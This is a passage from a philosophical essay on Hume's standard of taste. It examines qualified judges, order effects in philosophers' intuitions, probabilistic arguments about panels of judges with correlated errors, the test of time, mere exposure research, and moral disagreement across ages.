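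Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long as the rest, but the order influenced them just as much. It also had no less influence on philosophers who said they knew the problem well, were experts on it or already had a stable opinion about it. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the acts equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers (42% and 52%), though chance could explain the difference. The order no longer affected philosophers' support for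 the doctrine, which was 59% with Switch first and 62% with it second. So the evidence that philosophers' verdicts shift is stronger than the evidence that they adjust their principles to fit them.

The participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so both would save 200 on average. Others read the same choice described in terms of deaths, or a similar one about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the wording was about saving people, and 79% when it was about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer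 that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second story each person read, and it didn't.

Regina Rini objected to the 2012 experiment that philosophers with a settled view of a famous case would remember it. Those influenced by the order of the cases may have had no settled view, which would do little harm if they knew they had none and built no theories on their reactions. The 2015 results count against this, since people who claimed a stable opinion were no less influenced by the order. Rini replies that professionals may be reluctant to admit in a survey that their opinions are unstable.

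Philosophers do better in some later work. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann summarise their 2021 study of five biases in moral philosophers and laypeople. Only the choice between wording options in terms of saving or dying clearly swayed the philosophers. Laypeople also changed their view of a man who could lure a shark away from five swimmers towards a sixth, depending on whether the question mentioned the five he would save or the one he would kill. But the philosophers' overall advantage was not statistically significant, and Horvath and Wiegmann say the shark result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. They found no sign of the actor-observer bias, a difference between judging one's own conduct and another person's, which Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported in philosophers.

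Hume could say that these philosophers had practised on the wrong things, since they had studied arguments and short invented cases, while his judge of character learns from many real people and looks at each more than once. Training in ethics doesn't seem to improve conduct either. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) reports that professional ethicists behave no better on average than other professors. A person can judge well and act badly, so this isn't evidence that ethicists judge badly, but it gives outsiders one less reason to trust them.

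The order effects are a problem for comparison as well as practice. Everyone who read both stories compared them, and the result depended on which came first. Schwitzgebel thinks the wish to be consistent is part of the cause, so good sense might make the effect stronger. A judge could guard against this by rereading the first case after the second, as Hume advises for books.

Practice also improves a skill most reliably when people learn of their mistakes. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers get enough feedback on their intuitions. But they mostly hear whether their colleagues agree, and those colleagues may have seen the cases in the same order.

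## The joint verdict and blameless disagreement

Judges who have read two cases in the same order may agree only because of the order, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they are right. Hume nevertheless holds that the joint verdict of qualified judges, "wherever they are to be found, is the true standard of taste and beauty" (ST 23). He doesn't say how many judges it takes, how to combine their opinions or what to conclude when they differ.

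The word "standard" is also ambiguous. From 1889 to 1960 a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre, so nobody could have discovered that the bar was slightly shorter than a metre. A laboratory thermometer is a standard because we check cheaper thermometers against it, but its reading can be wrong, since water has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. If the joint verdict is like the bar, qualified judges make a poem good by agreeing that it is. If it is like the thermometer, they detect a merit that the poem already had.

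### The judges or the rules of art?

Jeffrey Wieand thinks the joint verdict is only a practical guide, and that the real standard is the rules of art. Shelley's *Hume's Double Standard of Taste* (1994) sets out Wieand's argument and disputes it. Wieand reasons that a standard cannot consist in the verdicts of people who may be wrong, and he thinks Hume's judges may be. Hume asks for a joint verdict, which would be pointless if the judges never disagreed, and when they disagree some of them must be mistaken. Sancho's kinsmen also each missed a flavour the other noticed.

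Shelley answers that people can disagree without anyone being mistaken, because Hume allows for differences that are "entirely blameless on both sides" (ST 28). We need a joint verdict to find out whether a particular difference is one of these. Suppose Clara admires a novel that Ben finds dull, and a qualified judge sides with Clara. Ben can say that he and the judge have different temperaments, but this explanation becomes harder to believe as more judges side with her. Still, a single qualified judge on Ben's side would vindicate him, so to prove him wrong Clara would need the agreement of every qualified judge, including the dead, the unborn and the merely possible. Shelley thinks the kinsmen's lapses show that they lacked delicacy.

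On Shelley's reading, Hume prefers the rules but has more confidence in the judges. Two people who accept the rule that too much ornament spoils prose can use it in every later dispute about an ornate book, whereas a verdict on one sermon settles only the dispute about that sermon. But Hume never works out the rules, while he does say what makes a good judge. Shelley also thinks the rules and the verdicts cannot conflict, because good judges recognise excellent works and bring other people to admire them, and the rules are generalisations from the works that everyone has come to admire.

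Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, takes the joint verdict to be Hume's only standard, though he thinks Hume needs the rules to prove that one person has more delicacy than another. Windsor finds a clear example of a rule at EPM 6.28. Painters and sculptors must balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure makes us think of falling and getting hurt. Suppose a painter shows an acrobat losing his footing, and every qualified judge admires the picture. Hume would have to change the rule, since he says at ST 9 that what pleases cannot be a fault. This is a good reason to agree with Windsor. A rule summarises what has pleased people so far, so it is useful evidence about a new work, but the judges' feelings can overturn it.

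### Real judges or ideal ones?

Shelley thinks the joint verdict can be the standard only if a qualified judge is never wrong. If any one of them could be wrong about a poem, then in principle they all could be. He finds some support in Hume's habit of calling the judge's qualities perfections. But no real critic is infallible, and no real group of critics agrees nearly all the time, so the judges must be ideal. That creates a worse problem for Hume, who lists the marks of a qualified judge so that we can find such judges and settle our disputes, but we can't consult judges who don't exist. Shelley concludes that Hume fails to supply a usable standard, though he thinks Hume is right that we trust some critics more than others and that doing so presupposes a standard.

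The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who dispute the ideal reading, including Paul Guyer and Stephanie Ross. Ross takes practice, comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice to be ways in which real critics improve their delicacy. Her reading fits Hume's language better, since he calls a true judge a "rare" character, not an impossible one, and asks where such critics are to be found (ST 23–24).

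Shelley's argument also assumes that a standard has to be infallible, as the metre bar is but the thermometer is not. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, usefully compares Hume's critics to judges in certain common-law traditions. A court's ruling settles a dispute even though a higher court may later find it mistaken. A joint verdict of real critics could have authority in the same way, until better or more numerous critics reached a different one.

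Real critics have this authority only if better qualifications make them more likely to be right. Sverdlik (1986), in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality*, doubts that they do. An amateur who disagrees with a specialist in Chinese pottery can grant that the specialist has more practice and still say that this vase falls in the specialist's blind spot. Sverdlik objects that even the claim that the specialist is more likely to be right assumes that opinions move smoothly towards the ideal as people learn. Someone who learns a little about classical music may go from thinking Tchaikovsky great to thinking him worthless. If an ideal judge would give Tchaikovsky 7 out of 10, a beginner who gives him 9 is closer than a student who has learned a little and gives him 3.

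Examples like this show that a little learning can make a judge worse, but not that it usually does. A specialist with a few blind spots may be right about most vases, so the amateur still needs a reason to think this one is an exception. That is harder to check if the qualified judges are ideal ones. In *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, Kieran (2008) argues that our responses to art depend on our character and life history, and that becoming a better critic can reshape our character. We are therefore unlikely to know reliably how even our own ideal counterparts would respond.

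### How many judges does it take?

Suppose the judges detect a fact, namely whether a poem would please people with sound faculties, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how likely a majority is to be right in such a case. With three judges, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time (0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784).

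The next table gives the results for larger panels. It also shows how often all the judges agree, and how often they are right when they do.

| Judges | Majority is right | All agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 37% | 93% |
| 5 | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| 9 | 90% | 4% | over 99.9% |

Hume's phrase "joint verdict" suggests unanimous agreement more than a majority vote, and unanimous agreement is much stronger evidence. But five judges with these abilities all agree on only about one poem in six. A majority vote among them always produces a verdict, which is wrong about 16% of the time.

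The calculation depends on each judge being right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%, so adding judges would make the verdict less reliable. Condorcet's result therefore supports Hume's refusal to poll the general public, most of whom he thinks judge under some imperfection or other (ST 23). It also makes Sverdlik's doubt very important, because if half-trained critics were usually wrong about Tchaikovsky, a hundred of them would be a worse guide than one.

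### When judges make the same mistakes

The table also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake gives us no reason to expect the same mistake from another. This is seldom true of real judges. Hume mentions acquaintances who grew up under one government and "early imbibed the same prejudices" (ST 1). He also says that good judges spread their approval, and that every new admirer of a real poet causes some further conversion (ST 27). A thousand admirers may therefore owe their opinion to two or three people.

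We can measure the damage when judges give ratings and we take the average. Suppose each judge's rating misses the correct one by an error with variance *v* (variance is the average squared size of the error). If the errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings has variance *v*/*n*, so nine judges cut it to a ninth. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Then the average has variance

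(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

because each judge's error overlaps with the errors of the *n* − 1 others. We can now ask how many independent judges would do equally well. Setting the expression equal to *v* divided by that number gives

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. A hundred such judges count as 1.98, slightly fewer than two independent judges, and no panel of them, however large, exceeds 1/0.5 = 2.

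This formula is about averages, but correlated errors also make majority votes less reliable. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time. Half the time they all repeat an opinion they got from the same teacher, who is also right 70% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. Their errors again correlate at 0.5. Their majority is right about 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for nine independent judges. Someone who wants a more reliable verdict should therefore look for judges with different educations, not just more judges. The same advice applies to panels of language models, which may have learned from much the same text.

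### If the verdict makes itself correct

This arithmetic doesn't apply if the joint verdict is like the metre bar. Saying that a judge is right 70% of the time compares her verdicts with the truth, and on this reading there is no truth about a poem until the judges agree. Their joint verdict is then right by definition, however many judges there are. A bias they all share isn't an error either. If every qualified judge dislikes satire because they all had the same schoolmaster, then satire is bad on this reading.

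Enlarging the panel can change the verdict but not improve it. Suppose a majority is enough, and two judges out of three like an ode. If two more judges join and both dislike it, the ode goes from good to bad, though nobody has learned anything or made a mistake. To avoid this, we could say that the standard is the verdict of all qualified judges, not just those on the panel. Five real judges would then be a sample of the whole body, and we could use Condorcet's arithmetic again to estimate what the whole body would say. "Right 70% of the time" would then mean that a judge agrees with the whole body 70% of the time.

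According to Windsor, Wieand suggests that the verdicts of true judges might conceivably "make it the case" that some things are beautiful even if we had no good way to identify the judges. Windsor replies that this would leave us with no reason to believe in a standard. For Hume, an idea means something only if we can trace it to experience, and we could not do that for judges nobody can identify.

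Hume's text mostly supports a position between the bar and the thermometer. Since Hume thinks some qualities are naturally fitted to please us, judges can miss a merit that was there before they met. But the merit depends on how people with sound faculties respond, so such people could not all be wrong about it in good conditions. Similarly, a tired audience can miss a funny joke, but a joke that nobody would laugh at in any mood isn't funny. If this is what Hume means, Condorcet's arithmetic applies to real panels, which are small and sometimes judge in poor conditions.

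### Ovid, Horace and Tacitus

Hume thinks that qualified judges will still differ because of "the different humours [temperaments] of particular men" and the manners and opinions of their age and country (ST 28). He considers neither a fault in anyone.

Temperament partly depends on age. A young man with warm passions enjoys love poetry, and an older one prefers reflections on how to live. At twenty his favourite author may be Ovid, who wrote about love affairs; at forty Horace, who wrote about moderation and friendship; and at fifty perhaps Tacitus, the grim historian of the emperors (ST 29). Hume says we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because his temperament resembles ours. People of the same age differ too. Some readers are quick to notice blemishes, and others forgive twenty absurdities for one moving line (ST 30).

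National manners matter because readers enjoy depictions of lives like their own. Hume's contemporaries had to make an effort to accept ancient princesses who fetched water from a spring and kings who cooked their own dinner (ST 31). English and French audiences did not enjoy Terence's *Andria* or Machiavelli's *Clizia*, in which the woman at the center of the plot never appears on stage. Hume thinks the ancient Greeks and the Italians kept her out of sight because they were reserved about women.

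Of these two kinds of variation, differences of custom are easier to overcome. Hume says we would try in vain to enter into the feelings of a reader much older or younger than we are, but "a man of learning and reflection" can make allowance for foreign manners (ST 31). He even says that being shocked by innocent old customs shows a false delicacy (ST 32), though he makes an exception for vicious ones. So a disagreement that comes from custom may be blameless in an ordinary theatre audience but still count against a qualified judge, who is supposed to place himself among the people for whom the author wrote.

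"Blameless" has to mean more than "excusable". Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, imagines Dave and Eve disagreeing about the price of milk in a shop. Dave says it is 50p because someone reliable told him so, and Eve correctly says it is 60p. Dave has done nothing unreasonable, but he is wrong. But when a reader of twenty prefers Ovid and a reader of fifty prefers Tacitus, Hume thinks neither has missed a fact about which author is better.

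Hume limits how far blameless variation can go. It affects the "degrees of our approbation or blame" and does not blur every boundary between beauty and deformity (ST 28). He says it is an error for a critic to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn all the rest, though almost everyone has a favourite kind (ST 30). The three readers might, for example, rate the three authors out of 10 like this (the numbers are invented):

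| Reader | Ovid | Horace | Tacitus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Aged 40 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Aged 50 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 7.3 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

All three readers think all three authors are good, and they could say so in a joint verdict. Their average scores also put Horace first, but only because of who is on the panel. If a second twenty-year-old with the same tastes as the first joins, the averages become 7.75 for Ovid, 7.5 for Horace and 7 for Tacitus, which puts Ovid first even though nobody has changed his mind.

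### Majority, average or agreement

An average can also hide a much deeper disagreement. Suppose five judges rate three new poems, and a rating of 6 or more means the judge thinks the poem is good. Under the average rule, a poem is good if its average rating is at least 6. Under the majority rule, it is good if at least three judges think so. Under the agreement-only rule, the panel gives a verdict only if all five judges agree on whether the poem is good.

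| Poem | Ratings | Average | Average rule | Majority rule | Agreement-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ode | 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.4 | Good | Good | Good |
| Elegy | 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 | 6.4 | Good | Good | No verdict |
| Satire | 5, 5, 5, 8, 9 | 6.4 | Good | Not good | No verdict |

All three poems average 6.4, which fairly describes every judge's view of the ode but no one's view of the elegy, which three judges love and two can't stand. A reader who buys the elegy expecting something fairly good will probably be delighted or disgusted. The majority rule does no better, because it classes the elegy as good and ignores the two judges who hate it. It fails differently on the satire, by giving three lukewarm judges more weight than two enthusiastic ones.

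The agreement-only rule is the closest to Hume's words, since he says that where a difference is blameless "we seek in vain for a standard" (ST 28). Baker develops a version of it, which he presents as inspired by Hume, not as an interpretation of him. On his version, an aesthetic claim is true if every ideal critic who has an opinion on it accepts it, false if every one of them rejects it, and otherwise neither. Baker also considers counting a claim as true if even one critic accepts it, but then "Mozart is better than Beethoven" and its denial could both be true.

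This theory explains why some disagreements seem blameless and others don't. Dave thinks Mozart is a better composer than Beethoven, and Eve thinks the opposite. Some ideal critics would probably agree with Dave and others with Eve, so neither is mistaken. But if Eve says that "Three Blind Mice" is better music than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, she is mistaken, because no ideal critic would agree. A simple relativist, who thinks a judgment is faultless whenever it fits the speaker's own taste, has trouble distinguishing the two cases.

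On Baker's theory, if Dave learns that ideal critics are divided about Mozart and Beethoven, he has to admit that his own opinion is not true, so it is unclear why he should keep it. Baker answers that we already accept something like this about the future. Some philosophers think claims about what will happen tomorrow are not yet true or false, but nobody thinks it wrong to have beliefs about tomorrow. Dave may keep his opinion because someone with every quality of a good critic could hold it. Baker concedes that Dave and Eve may then have little reason to argue.

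With real judges, the agreement-only rule too often gives no verdict. Suppose twenty qualified judges would all approve of a poem on a good day, but each has a 5% chance of misjudging it because of a headache or a careless reading. The chance that all twenty approve is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so most of the time the panel would give no verdict on a poem that they all really like. If we require only eighteen approvals, the chance of a verdict rises to about 92%. But if two judges dissent, we can't tell from the count whether they had headaches or have different and equally good taste. Someone has to talk to them to find out. Ben-Moshe's spectators, who compare their reactions as well as reporting them, are better placed to do this than a panel that only votes.

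### Telling a difference from a defect

Shelley's test for a blameless difference is whether even one qualified judge dissents. The test is hard to use because we must first know that the dissenter is qualified, and his dissent may be our main reason for doubting that he is. If we disqualify everyone who disagrees, the remaining judges will always be unanimous. We need a way to check a dissenter's qualifications without relying on his verdict.

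Alan Goldman describes how disagreements about taste proceed in a chapter of Aagaard-Mogensen and Forsey's *On Taste* (2019). On his account, people who disagree about a work usually begin by pointing out features the other may have missed. They also ask whether the other person is tired, biased, caught up in some emotion, or new to that kind of work. If they come to agree about all the work's non-aesthetic features, and neither has any of these problems, but they still respond differently, they have reached a difference of taste.

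This leaves prejudices that neither of them has noticed, so it also helps to look for patterns. Suppose a critic gives a low rating to a tender poem by a woman. We could ask her to rate it again a month later. If her rating jumps, the first one was probably a slip. If it stays low, we could look at her views on other poems. A critic who is cool about all tender poetry, whoever wrote it, probably has the kind of temperament that Hume excuses. One who likes tender poems by men but dislikes those by women has a prejudice. Repeated ratings also show whether judges really disagree with one another. Many of the wine judges whom Hodgson studied could not repeat their own scores, so some of the disagreement between them was probably noise rather than a difference of taste.

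Goldman thinks that differences of taste remain even among the best-qualified critics. One may find a work powerful while another finds it strident, or graceful while another finds it insipid. If both are knowledgeable and attentive, he sees no good reason to suppose that one of them is missing a value that is in the work. He concludes that aesthetic value is not an objective property, and that no principle lets us infer a work's merit from its other features. He still thinks that some people have better taste than others, but he doesn't believe that experience always brings people to the same preference. His sons have listened to a great deal of both rock and classical music, and they prefer rock.

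His argument is strong if critics really are equally qualified, but that is hard to establish. Two people can be equally knowledgeable and attentive while one has a finer ear, and Hume would say the other is missing something. Goldman and Hume agree that good judges sometimes differ blamelessly, but disagree about how often. Hume thinks the principles of taste are "nearly, if not entirely the same in all men" (ST 23), so he expects the judges to disagree mostly about favourites, as with Ovid and Tacitus. Goldman expects them to disagree about whether a work is any good, as with the elegy. If Goldman is right, we should look for critics who share our taste, which he thinks we already do when we decide what to read or see.

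Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, gives a reason for doing this. If a painting would please me in good conditions, I have some reason to see it. If it would please an ideal judge, I have a reason to see it only if I resemble the judge or want to have preferences like his. Kölbel therefore holds that I am correct to call a painting beautiful if I myself would respond to it with the right kind of pleasure in good conditions. Experts can still help me, because they notice things in the painting that I miss, but I can't simply adopt their verdicts unless we respond alike. He thinks some of this reasoning applies to moral judgment, but he finds the case there much less clear.

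## Durable admiration across ages and nations

A reader who doubts that he resembles any particular critic can look instead at which works very different people have continued to enjoy. Homer pleased audiences at Athens and Rome, and Hume observes that readers in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later, after great changes in government, religion and language (ST 11). Windsor thinks this is how Hume escapes the charge of circularity, because the rules of art that help identify delicate judges come from works that have lasted.

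### Why lasting praise is evidence

A reader's calm and attention fail easily, so Hume thinks we learn more about a work's power to please from "durable admiration" than from how its beauties strike us on one occasion (ST 10). Most of what distorts praise is limited to the author's own time and place. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, envy can hurt a good poet's reputation, and Hume thinks that merely knowing an author may lower our opinion of his work (ST 11). Foreigners and later generations have no reason to flatter or envy him. They have prejudices too, but different ones, and Hume says prejudices "never unite in celebrating any rival to the true genius" (ST 27).

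An invented example shows how much agreement across ages can matter. Out of 1,000 poems, 100 are good. Any one age admires 80% of the good poems and, through fashion or favour, 40% of the bad ones. That makes 80 good poems and 360 bad ones, so a poem it admires has an 18% chance of being good. If four ages judge independently, all four will admire about 41 of the good poems (0.8⁴ × 100) and 23 of the bad ones (0.4⁴ × 900), so a poem that all four admire has a 64% chance of being good.

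Over the four ages, 59 good poems also dropped out, so failing the test proves little. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, therefore draws conclusions only about works that pass. He points out that critics are subject to odder influences than the ones Hume lists. In a major music competition, for example, the randomly chosen order of performance affected how well musicians did, but accidents like that cannot explain centuries of agreement.

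Like the joint verdict, a lasting reputation might be evidence that a poem is good, or it might be what makes the poem good. If it made the poem good, a poem published this morning could not be good yet. Hume's wording favours the first view, since he says that a work's beauties show their force at once when envy and similar obstructions are gone (ST 11). Robson adds that survival alone is not enough. The judgment that the work is good has to last too. Publishers still print the Scottish poet William McGonagall more than a century after his death because his verse is so spectacularly bad.

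Hume even thinks taste is steadier than science. He says that Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes may replace one another, but Terence and Virgil keep their hold on everyone, and people who have given up Cicero's philosophy still admire his speeches (ST 26). The comparison is unfair because he judges the philosophers by whether people still believe them, but the poets only by whether people still enjoy them. Many readers who reject Plato's theories love his dialogues, and Plato probably has far more readers today than Terence.

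### Levinson's "real problem"

Someone who is happy reading thrillers may accept all this and still wonder why he should care. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard. Hume tells us whose enjoyment sets the standard, but he doesn't explain why other people should want to enjoy the same things.

According to Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Levinson thinks that a work's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, and that ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. His answer to the thriller reader goes roughly like this:

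1. Some works have moved people in very different ages and cultures, so they can probably give unusually rewarding experiences.
2. People who fully appreciate those works have shown that they can get such experiences from art.
3. When these people prefer one newer work to another, it is probably because they find it more rewarding.
4. A reader who learned to appreciate what they appreciate would therefore probably have more rewarding experiences than he has now.

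The thriller reader can resist the last step because he may not have the temperament for the books that critics love. Levinson can reply that critics were once ordinary readers who liked lesser works, so, unlike him, they can compare the two kinds of pleasure. That makes their testimony better than his. But the testimony of people who worked hard at Tolstoy and never came to enjoy him is also relevant, and we seldom hear it.

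Levinson later worried that ideal critics would all have the same preferences, so that anyone who became one would lose some individuality. He suggested that critics could still choose differently among equally good works. Riggle doubts that this is enough, because two critics may choose differently only because they are in the mood for different painters that day. He also suspects that the wish to be distinctive is a practical reason not to pursue the ideal, which would not count against it as an ideal of taste.

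### Schools, power and lost works

Levinson's first step assumes that works last because they are rewarding. The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith disputed this in *Contingencies of Value* (1988). She argued that a work lasts partly because it has already lasted. If it suits its early readers, it gets copied, quoted and taught, so later readers are more likely to meet it and learn to value what it offers. The people who decide what to copy and teach usually belong to the established classes and tend to keep works that, in a phrase Robson quotes, "reflect and reinforce establishment ideologies".

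Hume's own example is open to this objection. Educated Romans studied Homer at school, and the schools of Paris and London built their teaching on the Greek and Roman classics, so his four cities did not judge Homer independently. In the invented example, if the last three ages merely repeated the first age's verdict, a poem that all four admired would still have only an 18% chance of being good.

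Robson replies that critics influence one another but don't simply copy their predecessors. Later generations have often dropped works that an earlier age praised highly. He grants that privileged artists are more likely to enter the canon, but points out that most privileged artists who flattered the establishment never did. If he is right, privilege helps an artist get considered for the canon but is seldom enough to secure a place in it.

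The painter Caravaggio's reputation supports Robson, since critics eventually escaped an inherited opinion of his work, but the test took about 250 years. Windsor reports that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Historians often blame the attacks of a rival, Giovanni Baglione, and credit the critic Roberto Longhi with the recovery. Works that were lost, or that nobody preserved because of the artist's sex, race or class, cannot be reassessed in this way. Robson draws no conclusion from a work's failure to pass the test, so these cases don't count against the test, but it also cannot identify what is missing from the canon.

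### Does familiarity breed liking?

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they don't remember the encounters. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and it could sustain a canon even if the merit of the works contributed little.

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) tested the idea on Impressionist paintings. He paired 66 pictures linked to the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte each with a similar picture by the same artist. He and an assistant then counted 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images in 980 books from Cornell University's libraries. Adults tended to prefer the more frequently reproduced picture in each pair, regardless of whether they recognised it. Children did not show this preference. Hume could say that children lack practice, and that publishers choose the better pictures.

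To separate exposure from merit, Cutting briefly showed the paintings to a class of psychology students, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. These students chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students without the extra exposure did. For example, books reproduced Caillebotte's *Floor Scrapers* 61 times and a smaller version of it 10 times. In three studies of adults without the extra exposure, between 57% and 77% preferred the famous version, compared with 41% of the students who had the extra exposure.

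Cutting's paintings were all by respected artists, so he could not show what exposure does to bad art. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in which people repeatedly saw paintings and then said how much they liked them. Some were by the Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais and others by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called a "kitsch crime against aesthetics". Repeated exposure lowered people's liking for Kinkade's paintings but not for Millais's. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on the quality of the art.

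Accounts of the Millais result differ. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, says in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that people liked Millais more after exposure. Big Think reports little or no change, and that people liked Kinkade slightly more at the start. The drop for Kinkade is the firmer finding, and it resembles what Hume says of florid writing, which pleases at first but soon palls.

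Even so, the experiment compared only two painters, who differ in more than quality. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, pooled 268 curves from earlier experiments and found that liking typically rises with repetition and then falls. Liking for Kinkade's paintings may simply have begun to fall sooner. A follower of Hume would probably answer that losing their appeal quickly is one of the paintings' faults.

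Cutting's students were choosing between pictures of similar quality, and Hume admits "the natural equality of tastes" in such cases. Exposure may therefore have a considerable effect on which Monet painting becomes famous, but much less on whether Monet or Kinkade does.

### Slavery passed the same test

All four of Hume's cities admired Homer, and all four upheld slavery. Athens and Rome depended on slaves at home, and in 1757 France and Britain ruled colonies whose plantations ran on slave labour. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders the deaths of twelve slave women who have slept with his wife's suitors, and his son hangs them. Homer presents this as justice, and many generations of admirers did not object. People approved of husbands' authority over their wives in even more places and for at least as long.

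Different ages have different fashions, so their errors about poetry partly cancel out. Masters in every age have the same interest in slavery, and they or their friends wrote most of the books. If free men have a 95% chance of approving of a practice that benefits them when it is right, and a 90% chance when it is wrong, then four independent ages of approval raise the odds that it is right by a factor of only (0.95 ÷ 0.9)⁴, or about 1.24. For the poem, the factor was (0.8 ÷ 0.4)⁴ = 16.

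Hume did not think that long-lasting admiration settles moral questions. He says that the lack of humanity in Homer's heroes lessens the merit of the poems and gives modern authors an advantage (ST 32). Readers can enter into an old theory about the heavens with little trouble, but it takes "a very violent effort" to change their judgment of manners. Hume adds that a man confident of his moral standard rightly refuses to bend it for any writer (ST 33). But an Athenian slave-owner reading a modern novel that made a hero of a runaway slave could have been just as confident of his own standard.

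Hume had given a better argument five years earlier, in "Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations" (1752). He wrote that people who grow up with unlimited power over others show little humanity, and he described how Romans left old and sick slaves to starve on an island in the Tiber. This argument rests on slavery's effects on masters and slaves, as his general point of view requires, rather than on how many people have approved of it.

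### The Rhine and the Rhone

Hume's fullest treatment of moral diversity is "A Dialogue", which he published with the moral *Enquiry*. A traveller named Palamedes describes a nation called Fourli and its most admired citizen, Alcheic, who has married his sister, killed his infant child and murdered a friend who was also his benefactor. When the narrator is horrified, Palamedes reveals that he has been describing the ancient Athenians, with some details from Rome, including Brutus's part in killing Caesar. The narrator retaliates by describing the French as an Athenian might see them, as a people who think well of adulterers and whose gentlemen will kill a friend in a duel over a careless word.

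The narrator compares the moral differences between nations to two rivers. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes differently, but both rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity. An Athenian who let his baby die would have said he did it out of love, to spare the child a life of poverty. A French duellist would say he was defending his honour and showing courage. According to the narrator, people everywhere praise traits for being useful or agreeable to someone, but they disagree about which traits these are because their circumstances and beliefs differ.

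If so, evidence can settle many moral disagreements between ages. We could show the Athenian that poor children often live happily. But the slave-owner also praises what is useful, though he counts mainly its use to people like himself. He applies the same principle as his critics to fewer people, so their agreement on the principle does not show which of them is right.

Modern evidence also suggests a good deal of agreement. In a 2019 study, "Is It Good to Cooperate?", the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues searched ethnographers' records of 60 societies for moral judgments on seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people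 admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

This is much stronger evidence than Hume's four cities, because many of the 60 societies had little contact with one another. It fits his theory too, since all seven kinds of behaviour are useful to somebody. But Curry's team looked for approval of cooperation, and a society that praises loyalty to the group may also praise raids on its neighbours. Their list also includes deference to superiors, which masters demanded of slaves and husbands of wives. Approval of deference may be nearly universal partly because superiors everywhere like it and have more say in what a society teaches.

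### Could the people who paid object?

One repair would be to count approval of a practice only from times and places where the people it harmed could safely object. Under this rule, two thousand years of approval of slavery count for very little, because slaves who complained risked a beating or worse, and few could publish anything. When former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano (1789) and Frederick Douglass (1845) published their own stories, free readers learned things that masters had ignored or hidden. Hume's theory gives a reason for the rule, since the spectator has to sympathise with everyone who deals with the master and can't do that well if he never hears from most of them.

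But freedom to speak is not always enough. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men had brought women up from childhood to think submission was their ideal character. If he was right, even a contented wife's approval is weak evidence that her position is good. Babies, animals and people not yet born cannot speak at all. An objection also cannot be a veto, because somebody objects to almost everything. Burglars may object to laws against burglary, for example. The spectator may learn from an objection about a pain he had missed, but he still has to consider everyone else's.

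The rule is most useful where people change places. Someone who returns a favour this year may receive one next year, so his approval of gratitude takes account of both its burdens and its benefits. By contrast, few masters became slaves, and no husband in Mill's England could find out what it was like to be a wife. Of the seven kinds of behaviour in Curry's study, returning favours therefore passes most easily. Deference is more doubtful, except where subordinates usually become superiors, as many apprentices did.

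## From works of art to characters: where the analogy fails

Hume's qualified judges are critics of "the finer arts" (ST 23). Whether the same qualifications identify good judges of character depends on how closely characters resemble works of art, and Hume often suggests that the resemblance is close.

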